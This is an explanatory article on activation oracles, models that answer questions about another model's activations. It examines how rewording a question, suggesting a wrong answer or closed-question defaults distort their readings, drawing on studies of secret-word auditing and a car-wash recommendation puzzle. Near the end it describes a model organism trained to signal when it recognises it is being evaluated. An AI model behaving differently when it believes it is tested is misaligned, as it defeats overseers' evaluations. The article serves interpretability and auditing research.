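# How question wording and prompt text distort language-model readings of activations

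## How a language model is made to read activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another language model's internal state, with both questions and answers in plain language. A user runs the other model on some text, copies some of its activations into the oracle's prompt, and asks a question, such as whether the text was friendly or what secret word the model was trained not to reveal. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) introduced the name in *Activation Oracles*, where they trained four such models and tested them on auditing tasks. In one task, the model under inspection had learned to hint at a secret word without writing it, and the oracle had to name the word.

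Researchers were getting information out of models' internal states long before oracles existed, most commonly with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is true. With an oracle, a user can type any question instead of training a new probe for each property.

But the question is part of the oracle's prompt, which shapes what the oracle writes, so readings can go wrong in two ways. The answer can change when the user rewords the question without changing its meaning, or it can come from the oracle's own prompt instead of the other model's internal state.

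### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, of which Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, has 36. In each layer, an attention step draws information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and a second step transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their output to the vector they received, so each vector is a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

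An activation is this running total at one layer for one token. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so a text of 20 tokens gives 720 activations. The target model is the model whose activations someone wants to read, and the target prompt is the text it processes.

An activation usually holds information about more than its own token. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, took the activation at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of a 13-billion-parameter model and had the same model describe each one. The descriptions changed as the last token's activation took in information from the earlier words. The model described a country in the United Kingdom from the first two layers, a title that goes to the wife of the Prince of Wales by the fifth, and Diana herself at the sixth.

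### One reading, step by step

Any language model that puts activations into words is an activation reader, whether or not anyone trained it for the job. An activation oracle is a reader fine-tuned to answer free questions. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, set out the procedure in detail for the secret-word game. With Qwen3-8B as the target model, and "moon" as its secret, a reading goes like this:

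1. Run the target model on a target prompt, for example "Hint me".
2. Save its activations at one layer, here layer 18 of 36, for the last ten tokens.
3. Write the oracle's prompt. It opens with the layer number, continues with ten placeholders and ends with the oracle question, "What is the secret word in this text?" A placeholder is a dummy token that marks where an activation will go. Karvonen and colleagues use a question mark.
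4. Run the oracle on this prompt as far as an early layer, and there combine each saved activation with the oracle's own vector at the matching placeholder. This is the injection.
5. Let the remaining layers run, and let the oracle write its answer one token at a time.

The words "Hint me" are not in the oracle's prompt. The question includes the phrase "this text", but the only thing in the prompt it could refer to is a row of question marks. If the oracle answers "moon", the word must have come from the ten vectors or from a lucky guess.

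The oracle and the target model are normally the same chat model with two different adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the other weights stay fixed. The two models therefore encode information in much the same way. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original model and then used them to read activations from fine-tuned versions of it, as an auditor would. The training activations came from layers a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the model, and the line with the layer number identifies which layer the oracle is reading.

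### From patching to training

Reading activations this way did not at first involve any training. In Patchscopes, the reader is an ordinary language model, and the researcher writes one activation over the vector at a dummy token in a prompt made for the purpose. To find out whether a country's activation gives access to its largest city, one can use the prompt "The largest city in x", overwrite the vector at "x", and see how the model continues. (Ghandeharioun and colleagues use "target prompt" and "target model" for the reader's side, the reverse of the usage in the oracle literature.)

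Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, independently developed nearly the same method. Their prompt repeats a placeholder five times, and they overwrite all five with one activation at layer 3. The prompt ends with the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:", which the model completes. They noticed that the model tends to keep writing after it has named what the activation represents. After "Mount Everest", it may add that the mountain is a popular tourist attraction, whether or not the activation held anything about tourism. So they scored each output token by its probability with the activation inserted minus its probability without it, where a score near zero means the activation had little effect on that token.

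A reader that has not been fine-tuned has never processed a middle-layer vector in an early layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents fine-tuning as the solution to this mismatch. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a copy of the target model as the reader, using 16,732 question-and-answer examples. The target model receives an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the reader learns to answer questions about the instruction from the target model's activations. The reader receives one vector for each token, whereas methods without training insert a single vector.

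Karvonen and colleagues kept these system-prompt questions and added two much larger datasets. One consists of yes-or-no questions about a text, such as its sentiment, its tense, or whether it mentions London. The other asks the oracle to predict the tokens just before or just after where the activations came from, which needs no human labels and so can use any text. The whole set has about one million examples, or 65 million tokens. Training the Qwen3-8B oracle on it took roughly ten hours on one data-center GPU. They trained oracles for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B with the same method, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 with a modified version.

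### The injection formula

Earlier methods overwrite the reader's vector at the placeholder. The standard oracle adds to it. In the notation of Torrielli and colleagues, slightly simplified:

r′ = r + s · |r| · h / |h|

Here r is the oracle's own vector at a placeholder after the second layer, and h is the saved activation from the target model. The bars denote a vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The steering coefficient s, normally 1, sets the strength of the injection. The result r′ replaces r in the input to the oracle's third layer.

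Dividing h by its length leaves only its direction. Multiplying by |r| then gives it the same length as r, the oracle's own vector, so with s = 1 the formula adds two vectors of equal length. If they are at right angles, the sum is about 1.4 times as long as r. The rescaling lets the oracle use activations from different layers, whose typical lengths differ, without a separate adjustment for each layer. It also discards any information carried by the length of h.

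Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because, when they tried overwriting, the oracle's own vectors at the placeholders grew during training, 20-fold with injection after the first layer and 100,000-fold with injection after the second. The growth with second-layer injection occurred in every model family they tried. Addition with matched lengths prevented this growth. They preferred the second layer because, on Llama-3.3-70B, it gave about 10% lower training loss and better scores on all three evaluation tasks they ran with that model, though training loss did not differ significantly on the two smaller models. These results don't show that the oracle reads activations more faithfully with addition, and later oracles have used both stronger injection and overwriting.

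Addition keeps the placeholder's own state, r. At a question mark, r encodes the question mark and whatever the first two layers have drawn in from earlier in the prompt, such as the layer number. It does not encode the oracle question, because the question comes after the placeholders and the model attends only backwards. The words of the question have their own positions, which the injection doesn't change, and the oracle can attend to them when it writes its answer, just as it can attend to the placeholders.

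Overwriting would remove r and leave that route open. It may not fully remove the placeholder either. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared their reader's descriptions of famous and obscure subjects with the opening of the Wikipedia article. The match improved over the first five layers and then slowly declined. They suspected contamination from the placeholder, because a patch at a later layer leaves the placeholder's original state in all the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. In an oracle, only the first two layers retain that original state.

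### Where an answer can come from

The oracle is itself a language model, so its answer can draw on the injected activations, the words of its prompt, or knowledge it acquired in training.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on false records in which Japan's currency is the krone. The target prompt is "She flew home to Japan", and the activation at "Japan" encodes both the country and the false belief about its currency. The oracle question is "Which currency, for example the dollar, do people use in this country?"

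If the oracle answers "the krone", it has reported what the target model learned, because the word can only have come from the activation. If it answers "the dollar", it has taken the word from its own prompt. If it answers "the yen", it has identified the country as Japan from the activation and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. The yen is Japan's real currency, but it isn't what the target model learned. This is a case of text inversion, in which a reader reconstructs the text near an activation and answers from that alone.

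Without the false records, the target model would also answer "yen", so the oracle's answer could reflect either model's knowledge. This ambiguity is normal because the oracle and its target usually start out as the same model. To tell their knowledge apart, an experimenter has to give one model knowledge that the other lacks.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, gave the reader information that the target model lacked. They made up 200 people with invented countries, foods, drinks and games, and fine-tuned the reader, but not the target model (an 8-billion-parameter Llama), on their biographies. Then they ran the target model on prompts containing the names and asked the reader about the people. A faithful reading would score zero, since the target model had no information about them. A reader trained in the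 LatentQA manner scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing could account for some of the lower scores, and Patchscopes got credit if any one of many attempts contained the right answer. But even a guess had to use words that only the reader had learned. As in the yen example, the activation carried the name and the reader filled in the rest.

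Separating what the oracle reads from what it adds is harder when it infers something from information the activations do hold. Anthropic's summary of the oracle work gives the example of a target model whose activations hold several facts about a user. An oracle might combine those facts and answer that the user is Irish, even though the target model never drew that conclusion. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already made the general point that, in patching, the layers above the patch can add information that was not in the vector.

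*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) gives a small example of how a prompt's wording can affect the output. The experiment averaged a model's activations over a scientific document and inserted the result into a prompt for the same model, with no training. One version of the prompt read "Document: ?" and asked for the topic in one sentence. The model replied that the document was empty, which is a sensible answer to the visible text, where the document is just a question mark. When the prompt instead announced a scientific abstract and left the model to continue, the output did carry information about the topic, so the earlier reply did not show that the activations lacked that information.

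Training makes an oracle much better than this at using its placeholders, but does not teach it to decline to answer. Karvonen and colleagues observe that their oracles, which were not trained to express uncertainty, often answer even when their confidence is low. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspect that the system-prompt questions worsen this problem. Many of these questions ask for details that are hard to retrieve from the activations, and an oracle that must always answer learns to guess. When the activations don't supply the guess, the oracle can draw only on the prompt and its own knowledge.

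### Paraphrase robustness and question copying

An oracle has paraphrase robustness if it gives the same answer about the same activations when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. In the invented case, "What money do people spend in this country?" should get the same answer as the original question. If one wording gets "the krone" and the other gets "the yen", the activations cannot explain the difference, because they are identical. Chance must also be ruled out, because an oracle that samples its words at random can give two answers to the same wording. Robustness is a weaker property than accuracy, because an oracle that replies "the yen" to every wording is perfectly robust but gives no information about what the target model learned.

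Question copying occurs when an oracle answers with words from the question instead of information from the activations. It can make the oracle less robust to paraphrase. If a question includes "for example the dollar", an oracle that copies will answer "the dollar", and if the example is changed to the euro, it will change its answer to match. Copying can also make an oracle seem robust when it isn't, because if every rewording keeps "the dollar", the oracle will give the same wrong answer each time.

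How much practice an oracle gets with varied wording depends on the training task. Karvonen and colleagues describe their questions as follows.

| Training task | Examples | Wording of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby tokens | 600,000 | One stated form, with the number of tokens and the direction filled in |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Around 20 paraphrased templates for each task |
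| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Open questions from the LatentQA data |

Three fifths of the examples thus follow a single wording. Paraphrased questions appear mainly in the classification data, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rewordings and the answer is always yes or no. Open questions, the kind an auditor would most want to ask, make up about 6% of the total. Pan and colleagues had a language model write them and told it to make them diverse and not to give away the answer, which should discourage copying a little. This diversity comes from asking different questions rather than rewording the same one. Karvonen and colleagues describe no step that puts one open question in several wordings and trains the oracle to answer all of them alike. Ordinary fine-tuning scores each example separately, so it has no term that penalizes disagreement between two wordings.

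In their own tests, they wrote two oracle questions by hand for each secret-keeping task and kept whichever did better on a validation set. For the classification tasks held out of training, they asked the oracle about each example in three randomly drawn wordings and pooled the results. The pooled accuracy doesn't show how often the three wordings led to the same answer.

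## Rewording questions about countries, athletes and products

To test whether different wordings get the same answer, Li and colleagues scored each wording separately on the same activations, in an appendix to the study that also contained the invented people. They compared a reader trained on the LatentQA data with Patchscopes. Rewording the question lowered both readers' accuracy a little on average, and by a lot in one task. Prompts that suggested a wrong answer lowered accuracy more than rewording did.

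### Six tasks, seven prompts each

The tasks use simple facts, each with a subject, a relation and an answer, such as United States, currency, dollar. The target model processes a short fragment of text that mentions the subject. One fragment reads "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", and the expected answer is Spain. The reader's prompt gives the relation but not the subject, as in "The country of origin for x", so the reader has to get "paella" from the activations.

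In the main experiments, the same chat model, either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Ministral-8B-Instruct, served as both target and reader. The trained reader received the activations of every token in the fragment, while Patchscopes received only those of the last token, inserted at the "x". For the rewording test, Li and colleagues took activations from layer 15 only. They counted a reader's output, which could be up to 20 tokens long, as correct if it contained the expected answer.

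The table below lists the tasks with their original wordings. Each score is the share of correct answers at layer 15 with Llama in the main experiments.

| Fact | Examples | Original wording | Trained reader | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | The official currency of x | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Country a food comes from | 36 | The birthplace of origin for x | 0.30 | 0.09 |
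| Position of an athlete | 1,344 | In their sport, the position played by x | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Sport of an athlete | 1,088 | The professional sport played by x | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | The company which developed x | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | The name of the constellation including x | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Claude 4 Sonnet wrote four rewordings for each task, 24 in all. For currencies, they are "The monetary unit of x", "The legal tender of x", "The national currency of x" and "What is the official currency? x". In every task, the fourth rewording is a direct question followed by "x" rather than an unfinished statement.

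Li and colleagues wrote two more prompts per task by hand, each suggesting a wrong answer. Both start with a question such as "What is the official currency?" One then tentatively suggests an answer ("I think the official currency is the...", followed by "but I'm not sure"), and the other states that the currency "must be" a certain one. They drew the suggested answer at random from the task's other possible answers. The idea came from research on models' written reasoning, where experimenters insert a suggested answer to see whether the reasoning mentions its influence.

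### The average loss

Accuracy fell by an average of 0.044 for the trained reader and 0.014 for Patchscopes across all tasks and rewordings. The worst case was the food task, where the rewording "The birthplace of x" reduced performance by as much as 60%.

That 60% must be a relative loss, because neither reader had 60 percentage points to lose on this task. If the loss was the trained reader's, its score would fall from the 0.30 in the table to 0.12, or from about 11 correct answers to about 4 out of 36. So the most dramatic number in the experiment may reflect a net loss of only seven correct answers. It would also make up about a sixth of the trained reader's average loss if each of the 24 rewordings counted equally, although the food task has only 1% of the examples.

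Patchscopes' score fell less than the trained reader's in absolute terms, but about twice as much relative to its average. The scores in the table average just under 0.10 for Patchscopes and 0.61 for the trained reader, so Patchscopes' fall of 0.014 is about 15% of its average, while the trained reader's fall of 0.044 is about 7%. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison. It is inferred from two parts of the paper and assumes that the rewording test used the same configuration as the table. It holds whichever model they used, since the Ministral averages are similar (0.63 for the trained reader and a little under 0.09 for Patchscopes).

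Even the 15% estimate is uncertain, because the paper gives two sets of scores for Patchscopes with Llama, both for activations from layer 15 inserted into the reader's first layer. The sets average 0.095 and 0.118, and the gap between these averages is larger than the estimated effect of rewording.

The configuration matters because in the main experiments Patchscopes had one attempt for each layer of the reader, and a single success was enough. Its average score under that rule was 0.38. If the rewording test used the same rule, the score had more room to fall, but the rule would hide much of the effect of wording, because Patchscopes loses a point only when the rewording makes every previously successful attempt fail. Either way, the small loss is poor evidence that Patchscopes is robust.

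An average change in accuracy is also a poor measure of how many answers changed. If a reader gets 61 of 100 examples right with the original wording and 57 with a rewording, its accuracy falls by 0.04, roughly the trained reader's average loss. Perhaps four right answers became wrong and nothing else changed, or perhaps 43 right answers became wrong and 39 wrong ones became right, which changes the result on 82 examples. Accuracy also stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another. Measuring paraphrase robustness therefore requires comparing the answers example by example.

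### The New Zealand coin

Li and colleagues print the outputs for one example under all seven prompts. The target model processed the fragment "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin," and the readers had to name the country's currency.

| Prompt | Trained reader | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| The official currency of x (original) | New Zealand fifty-cent coin | UAE dirham |
| The monetary unit of x | New Zealand dollar | Peso, then US dollar |
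| The legal tender of x | New Zealand fifty-cent coin | A quiz question about attractive designs |
| The national currency of x | Fifty-cent coin | Peso, with a mention of the Philippines |
| What is the official currency? x | New Zealand dollar | Dominican peso |
| "I think...", suggesting the forint | New Zealand dollar, "not the Forint" | No currency, but a mention of Saudi Arabia |
| "Must be...", suggesting the shekel | Shekel | CFA franc |

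The trained reader clearly got some information from the activations, because its answers mention New Zealand and a coin, and none of the prompts mentions either. For three of the five neutral wordings, it recovered the fragment and then gave a phrase from it as the currency. "Dollar" is not in the fragment, so it could reflect either model's knowledge, as could the yen in the invented case.

The most informative comparison is between the original wording (an unfinished statement) and the direct question. Both use the phrase "official currency", so a synonym can't explain why the reader gave the coin for the statement and the dollar for the question. One possible reason is that the LatentQA data consist of questions, which makes the direct question closer to the reader's training data, but a single example can't establish this.

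This example counts as an improvement in the averages because the reader answered incorrectly with the original wording and correctly with two of the four rewordings, even though it was plainly inconsistent. Rewording can also help a later oracle. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), changing only the question raised the number of correct readings from 2 to 7 out of 16 on the same activations.

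With "The legal tender of x", the trained reader's full answer was "The legal tender of x is the New Zealand fifty-cent coin." Under the other neutral wordings, it had replaced the "x" with "New Zealand". Here it copied the "x", although the rest of the answer shows that it had identified the country. The trained reader gets its activations separately, not at the "x" as Patchscopes does, so the "x" apparently stayed in the question as an ordinary letter. This copying is harmless because anyone reading the answer would notice a stray "x", but a plausible word copied from the question would be much harder to notice.

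None of the Patchscopes outputs included New Zealand. They were highly sensitive to the wording and differed under nearly every prompt, ranging from dirhams to a quiz question. But its answer to the original question was already wrong, so no rewording could lower its score. A rewording could raise the score by accident, because the output that ends with the US dollar counts as correct if the expected answer is only "dollar". Patchscopes also had less information here, because it did not receive the activations at "New Zealand".

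### Whether the rewordings ask the same thing

A drop in accuracy is evidence against paraphrase robustness only if the rewording keeps the meaning. Several of the 24 rewordings that Li and colleagues describe as semantically similar allow a different correct answer.

The clearest case is the product task. "The company which developed x" can only refer to a company, but "The creator of x" can also refer to a person. If the product is the PlayStation, the expected answer is Sony. A reader that names Ken Kutaragi, the engineer who led its development, gives a good answer to the second wording but gets no credit, because only the company's name is scored as correct.

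In other tasks, too, rewording a question can change which answers are acceptable. A fifty-cent coin is legal tender in New Zealand, so the trained reader's answer is defensible for "The legal tender of x" but not for "The official currency of x". The star Dubhe is in the constellation Ursa Major, but "The star group that includes x" could equally mean the Big Dipper.

The same objection applies to the food wording that lost up to 60%. A birthplace can be a town or a region, and paella's is usually said to be Valencia. The appendix prints the original wording for this task as "The birthplace of origin for x", which is odd, and elsewhere as "The country of origin for x". If the experiment used the second version, the rewording removed the only word that specified a country. Even with "country" in the prompt, the trained reader once gave paella's country of origin as the Balearic Islands, which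 are in the fragment. Without that word, such answers would presumably be more common, and at least some of the 60% loss would come from the change in the question rather than from instability in the reader.

Wording can also affect the score by changing the length of the answer. The food task includes a fragment about a battalion that conceded a place called Pho Lai, presumably because "pho" is also a Vietnamese noodle soup. The trained reader began by restating the question, including the battalion and the place name, and its output broke off at "is the" before it named a country, apparently because it had reached the 20-token limit. Any rewording that makes a reader restate more of the question leaves fewer tokens for the answer, so the score can fall even if the reader would have ended with the same word.

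Testing all five wordings on a model that can see the fragment itself would help separate these causes. If that model also did worse with "The birthplace of x", the wording or the scoring would be at fault. If it did equally well with all five, the instability would have to come from how the reader uses activations. Li and colleagues ran a text-only baseline in their main experiments, but they present it as a test of whether the tasks require activations, not as a control for the rewordings. They summarize the problem by saying that reading activations is too sensitive to phrasing in the same way as "prompting generally", which leaves open how much of the problem is specific to activations.

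None of this accounts for the coin example. The dollar is the correct answer for both "official currency" and "national currency", but the reader answered both with a coin. It then gave the dollar when "official currency" was reworded as a question.

### Suggesting a wrong answer

The prompts with a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy more than the neutral rewordings did, especially for the trained reader. Patchscopes' accuracy again fell much less, though it is again unclear how far it could have fallen. Li and colleagues conclude that a reader's output can depend more on the contents of its prompt and less on the activations.

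In the coin example, the direct question alone produced the right answer, the New Zealand dollar, so it is the fair baseline for the two longer prompts that begin with it. With the forint added as a suggestion, the trained reader still gave the New Zealand dollar and corrected the suggestion. With a firm assertion that the currency was the shekel, the reader answered that the official currency "is indeed the Shekel". The shekel answer is a clear case of question copying, since the word is in the prompt and nothing in the fragment points to it.

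The confident prompt misled the reader and the tentative one didn't, but confidence may not explain the difference. The two prompts also suggested different currencies, and the reader may assign one a higher probability than the other. In the task about an athlete's position, the tentative prompt also sounds partly confident, since it reads "I think the position must be...". Suggesting the same wrong answer in both forms would isolate the effect of confidence.

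The fall in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how often a reader follows a suggestion. The extra sentence suggesting the shekel could disrupt a reader's processing of the question and lead it to answer "peso", which would lower its accuracy as much as copying "shekel" would. A direct measure is how often the reader gives the suggested word as its answer, compared with how often it gives that word without the suggestion. Only answers should count, because the reader's correction in the forint case, "not the Forint", also contains the suggested word. It would also help if some prompts suggested the right answer, since none of these do. A reader that only copies would score very well on those prompts, and the gap between its scores with right and wrong suggestions would show how much it depends on the prompt.

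The Patchscopes results are also uncertain because some of the suggestion prompts, including both for an athlete's position, appear in the paper without an "x". If Li and colleagues ran them in that form, the prompts had no placeholder to receive the activation, and the output could reflect only the prompt. A printing error is more likely, because the currency prompts appear with the "x" in one table and without it in another.

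Li and colleagues also noticed that the readers were more likely to reject a wrong suggestion about a common subject, such as the United States, than about a less common one, such as Ukraine. They attribute the readers' ability to accept or reject suggestions to the chat training of the underlying models. In a conversation, a user's remarks are often useful evidence, and chat training rewards models for taking them into account. A reader of activations should give such remarks no weight, because the person asking usually doesn't know the answer.

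The difference between common and uncommon subjects suggests that the reader's own knowledge helps it resist false suggestions. To reject the shekel, a reader has to recover the country from the activations and have some information about its real currency. For a familiar country, it already has that information. If this explanation is right, suggestions are most likely to mislead the reader when it has no independent information about the answer, as when an auditor asks about something that only the target model has learned. The six tasks can't test this directly, because they use public facts that both models could have learned.

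### What a single layer can show

The activations within each task were the same for every wording, so any systematic difference between wordings had to arise in the reader or in the scoring. One layer is enough to establish that, but not to estimate how large the effect is in general.

Layer 15 is a favorable choice for the trained reader, because its training activations came from that layer. Its average score across the six tasks was nearly the same over the first 15 layers together (0.64) as at layer 15 alone (0.61). The food task was an exception, with 0.45 over all 15 layers and 0.30 at layer 15. That difference of 0.15 is almost as large as the 0.18 by which the worst rewording would have lowered the score under the assumptions above. The wording "The birthplace of x" might do equally badly at every layer, or only where the food is already hard to read.

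Li and colleagues warn that using more layers for Patchscopes could reveal greater variation. At layer 15, most of its answers were wrong with the original wording, so a fair test would start from layers where it does well and then check whether its right answers stay right when the wording changes.

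## An open question fails where a closed one succeeds

Li and colleagues reworded their questions without naming the possible answers. Heejin Jo made a larger change in *Committed Before Reasoning*, from an open question to one that offers two answers. The open question rarely recovered the target model's answer, even from activations taken at the answer itself, while the closed question usually did. But an oracle given two answers will pick one even when the activations contain neither, so both its successes and its failures need checking.

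### Walk or drive

In the target prompt, a user wants to wash a car, says the car wash is 100 meters away, and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the puzzle to a Mastodon post that gave the distance as 50 meters. Chat models tend to recommend walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, meaning that the models recommend the best way to cover the stated distance without accounting for the unstated fact that the car has to come along.

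Jo collected 210 replies from Qwen3-8B under five system prompts. Half of the replies included written reasoning before the answer. The model recommended walking in 194 replies, driving in 10 and neither in 6. It still recommended walking at least 85% of the time under each of the two system prompts that mentioned the car was in the user's driveway.

Jo then tested whether an oracle could read the recommendation before the model had written it. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso predicted models' answers with linear probes on the last token before the reasoning began, so the information may well be present that early. Jo used the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3-8B, with activations from layer 18 of 36. The oracle always wrote its most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain any difference between wordings.

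The test used 22 of the replies, 16 that recommended walking and 6 that recommended driving. In each reply, Jo located the token where the recommendation begins and took activations from six places. Five range from the start of the reply to the tokens just before the recommendation. The sixth starts at the recommendation and continues for eight more tokens.

That sixth place is the positive control, a test on activations known to contain the answer. By then the model has written its recommendation, so an oracle that can handle the question should be able to name it. If the oracle fails there, its failure at an earlier place can't be used to judge whether the model had settled on an answer. Before comparing questions, Jo set the pass mark at roughly 10 of the 16 walking replies.

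### Three wordings on the same activations

The original oracle question, "What answer is this model going to give?", failed the control with all three methods Jo tried for supplying the activations. The oracle named walking for 3 of the 16 replies when given a single activation, and also for 3 when given five activations separately, with a majority vote over its answers. With a whole segment injected at once, it named walking for 2.

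Voting helps when errors are random, because different errors tend to cancel out. Here the errors were nearly all the same. For 10 of the 16 replies, at least four of the five votes were "no answer".

Jo then kept the activations, the positions and the segment injection fixed and changed only the question.

| Oracle question | Correct readings of "walk", out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 |
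| What is the model recommending? | 7 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 |

Every question ran on the same 16 replies, so the results would best be compared reply by reply, but Jo gives only the totals. These imply that between the first question and the third, the oracle lost at most 2 correct readings and gained between 9 and 11. A sign test, which calculates how often coin flips would split the changed replies that unevenly, gives a two-sided p-value between 0.004 and 0.02, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The evidence that the middle question differs from the other two is weaker. Even if the oracle lost no correct readings at either step, the p-values would be 0.06 for the rise from 2 to 7 and 0.13 for the rise from 7 to 11.

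The size of the effect is also uncertain. A score of 11 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 86%, and it clears the pass mark by one reply. All the readings come from one model, one user question and one layer. The replies weren't a random sample. Jo took the first ones in which an automatic scorer could locate the recommendation, but had already replaced that scorer for labeling replies because it did the job badly. It located no recommendation in four of the ten driving replies, so only six remain.

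The first question still failed, even though the oracle gave the right word for most of the replies when Jo changed the question and used the same activations. Had Jo stopped at the first question, Jo would naturally have concluded that the oracle cannot read the model's recommendation, or that the recommendation isn't in the activations at layer 18.

### What the oracle answers when there is nothing to read

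An oracle asked an open question will rarely answer "walk" by chance, because it could write almost anything. A closed question leaves two likely answers, and an oracle with no information will still tend to give one of them. Accuracy on the closed question therefore means little unless we know which answer the oracle gives by default and how often.

To measure this, Jo put the closed question to the oracle with activations from eight unrelated prompts about subjects such as philosophy, arithmetic, recipes and code. Of 24 readings, 19 were "drive", 4 were "walk" and one mentioned both, which Jo left out. On this evidence, the default alone would produce

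16 × 4/23 ≈ 2.8

readings of "walk" in 16 trials, so the observed 11 is about four times what an oracle with nothing to read would give. If the default had run the other way, with "walk" in 19 of 23 readings, it would have produced about 13 in 16 trials, and the same score of 11 would have been no evidence of reading at all. Defaults of this kind aren't special to walking and driving: Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of what the question is.

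The baseline also allows a rough correction for guessing. Suppose the oracle reads the recommendation correctly in a share q of the replies and falls back on its default in the rest. Then

q + (1 − q) × 4/23 = 11/16

which gives q ≈ 0.62, or about 10 replies out of 16. Jo ran no baseline for the two open questions, but "walk" is an unlikely thing to say about a recipe, so their scores of 2 and 7 probably need little correction. Once guessing is taken out, the advantage of the closed question over "What is the model recommending?" shrinks from four replies to about three.

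The same default makes the control one-sided. A reading of "drive" is weak evidence, because the oracle gives that answer to nearly everything. For the six driving replies, the oracle answered "drive" at the recommendation in three. Jo rightly treats this result as uninformative, but it is a little worse than that, because the default alone would have produced about five "drive" answers.

### The oracle's own opinion about car washes

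This low score points to a gap in the baseline. The unrelated prompts show what the oracle answers when the activations have nothing to do with cars, but not when they carry the user's question without a recommendation. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B recommends walking in about 95% of the replies that recommend either walking or driving. If the oracle can decode from the activations that someone wants to get to a car wash 100 meters away, it may answer the user's question itself, probably with "walk". That would be text inversion, like the yen in the invented case about Japan.

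Two more of Jo's results fit this explanation. First, including the recommendation in the activations barely helped. For the walking replies, the closed question produced 6, 8, 9, 12 and 10 readings of "walk" at the five earlier places, in order, and 11 at the recommendation. If the oracle were reading the written recommendation, it should have done clearly better there.

The second concerns the six replies that ended with the right answer. In five of them, the oracle answered "walk" just before the model recommended driving. Jo suggests that the target model initially leans toward walking and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this late in the reply. This is plausible because nine of the ten driving replies in the whole collection came with written reasoning. But the override would have to come very late, and it would not explain why the oracle still failed to answer "drive" in half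 of these six replies after the model had recommended driving. An oracle that supplies its own answer would produce both results. Six replies are too few to decide between the two explanations.

A better baseline would keep the topic but change the target model's answer to one the oracle disagrees with. For example, the target model could be fine-tuned to recommend driving over any distance. Moving the car wash 30 kilometers away would be less useful, because both models would presumably favor driving. With the fine-tuned model, readings of "drive" would be unlikely to reflect the oracle's own opinion, although the default toward "drive" would still have to be subtracted from the score.

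Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested a closed question with stronger safeguards. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognized that someone was testing it, then asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They compared the scores the oracle gave the two options rather than counting its answers. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reply with the sign scores higher for "evaluation" than a randomly chosen reply without it, which is 0.5 by chance. A default toward one answer raises or lowers every score together, so it can't improve the AUC.

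They also put the same question, with the same activations, to the model with its oracle adapter switched off. When the model could use its best of 18 combinations of layer and question format in each case, the median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.632 with the adapter and 0.580 without it. The score without the adapter fell to 0.362 with the version of the question that worked best for the oracle, but that comparison favors the oracle. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the oracle adds at most a little. Jo reports neither this comparison nor a version of the question with "drive" before "walk", so the order of the two options may also have affected the score of 11.

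### Checking for nearby words

In a simpler form of text inversion, the oracle would pick up the word "walk" from the text around an activation. The model's reasoning about the car wash uses both "walk" and "drive" often. Jo checked for this in all 110 readings from before the recommendation, five for each of the 22 replies.

The injected activations came from five-token segments. The oracle answered "walk" for 2 of the 8 segments that contained "walk" and for 64 of the 102 that didn't. Eight of those 102 contained "drive" or "driving", and the oracle answered "walk" for five of them. So it was not just repeating words from the injected tokens. The printed example is less convincing than the count, however, because its tokens are "not need to drive", and a reader that reconstructed and understood this phrase would also answer "walk".

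Jo next checked which of the two words appeared within 25 tokens of each reading. The oracle answered "walk" in 12 of the 13 cases where only "walk" appeared, and "drive" in 3 of the 6 where only "drive" did. These answers did follow the surrounding words, and Jo discounts them. Most readings (89 of 110) had both words nearby. Among these, the oracle answered "walk" 52 times and "drive" 20 times, even though its default is "drive".

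Readings from the same reply tend to resemble one another, so Jo also compared the majority reading of each reply. Where both words were nearby, "walk" had the majority in 9 of the 16 walking replies and all 6 driving replies, compared with 1 of the 8 unrelated prompts. The difference from the unrelated prompts is borderline for the walking replies (p = 0.051) and stronger for the driving replies (p = 0.002).

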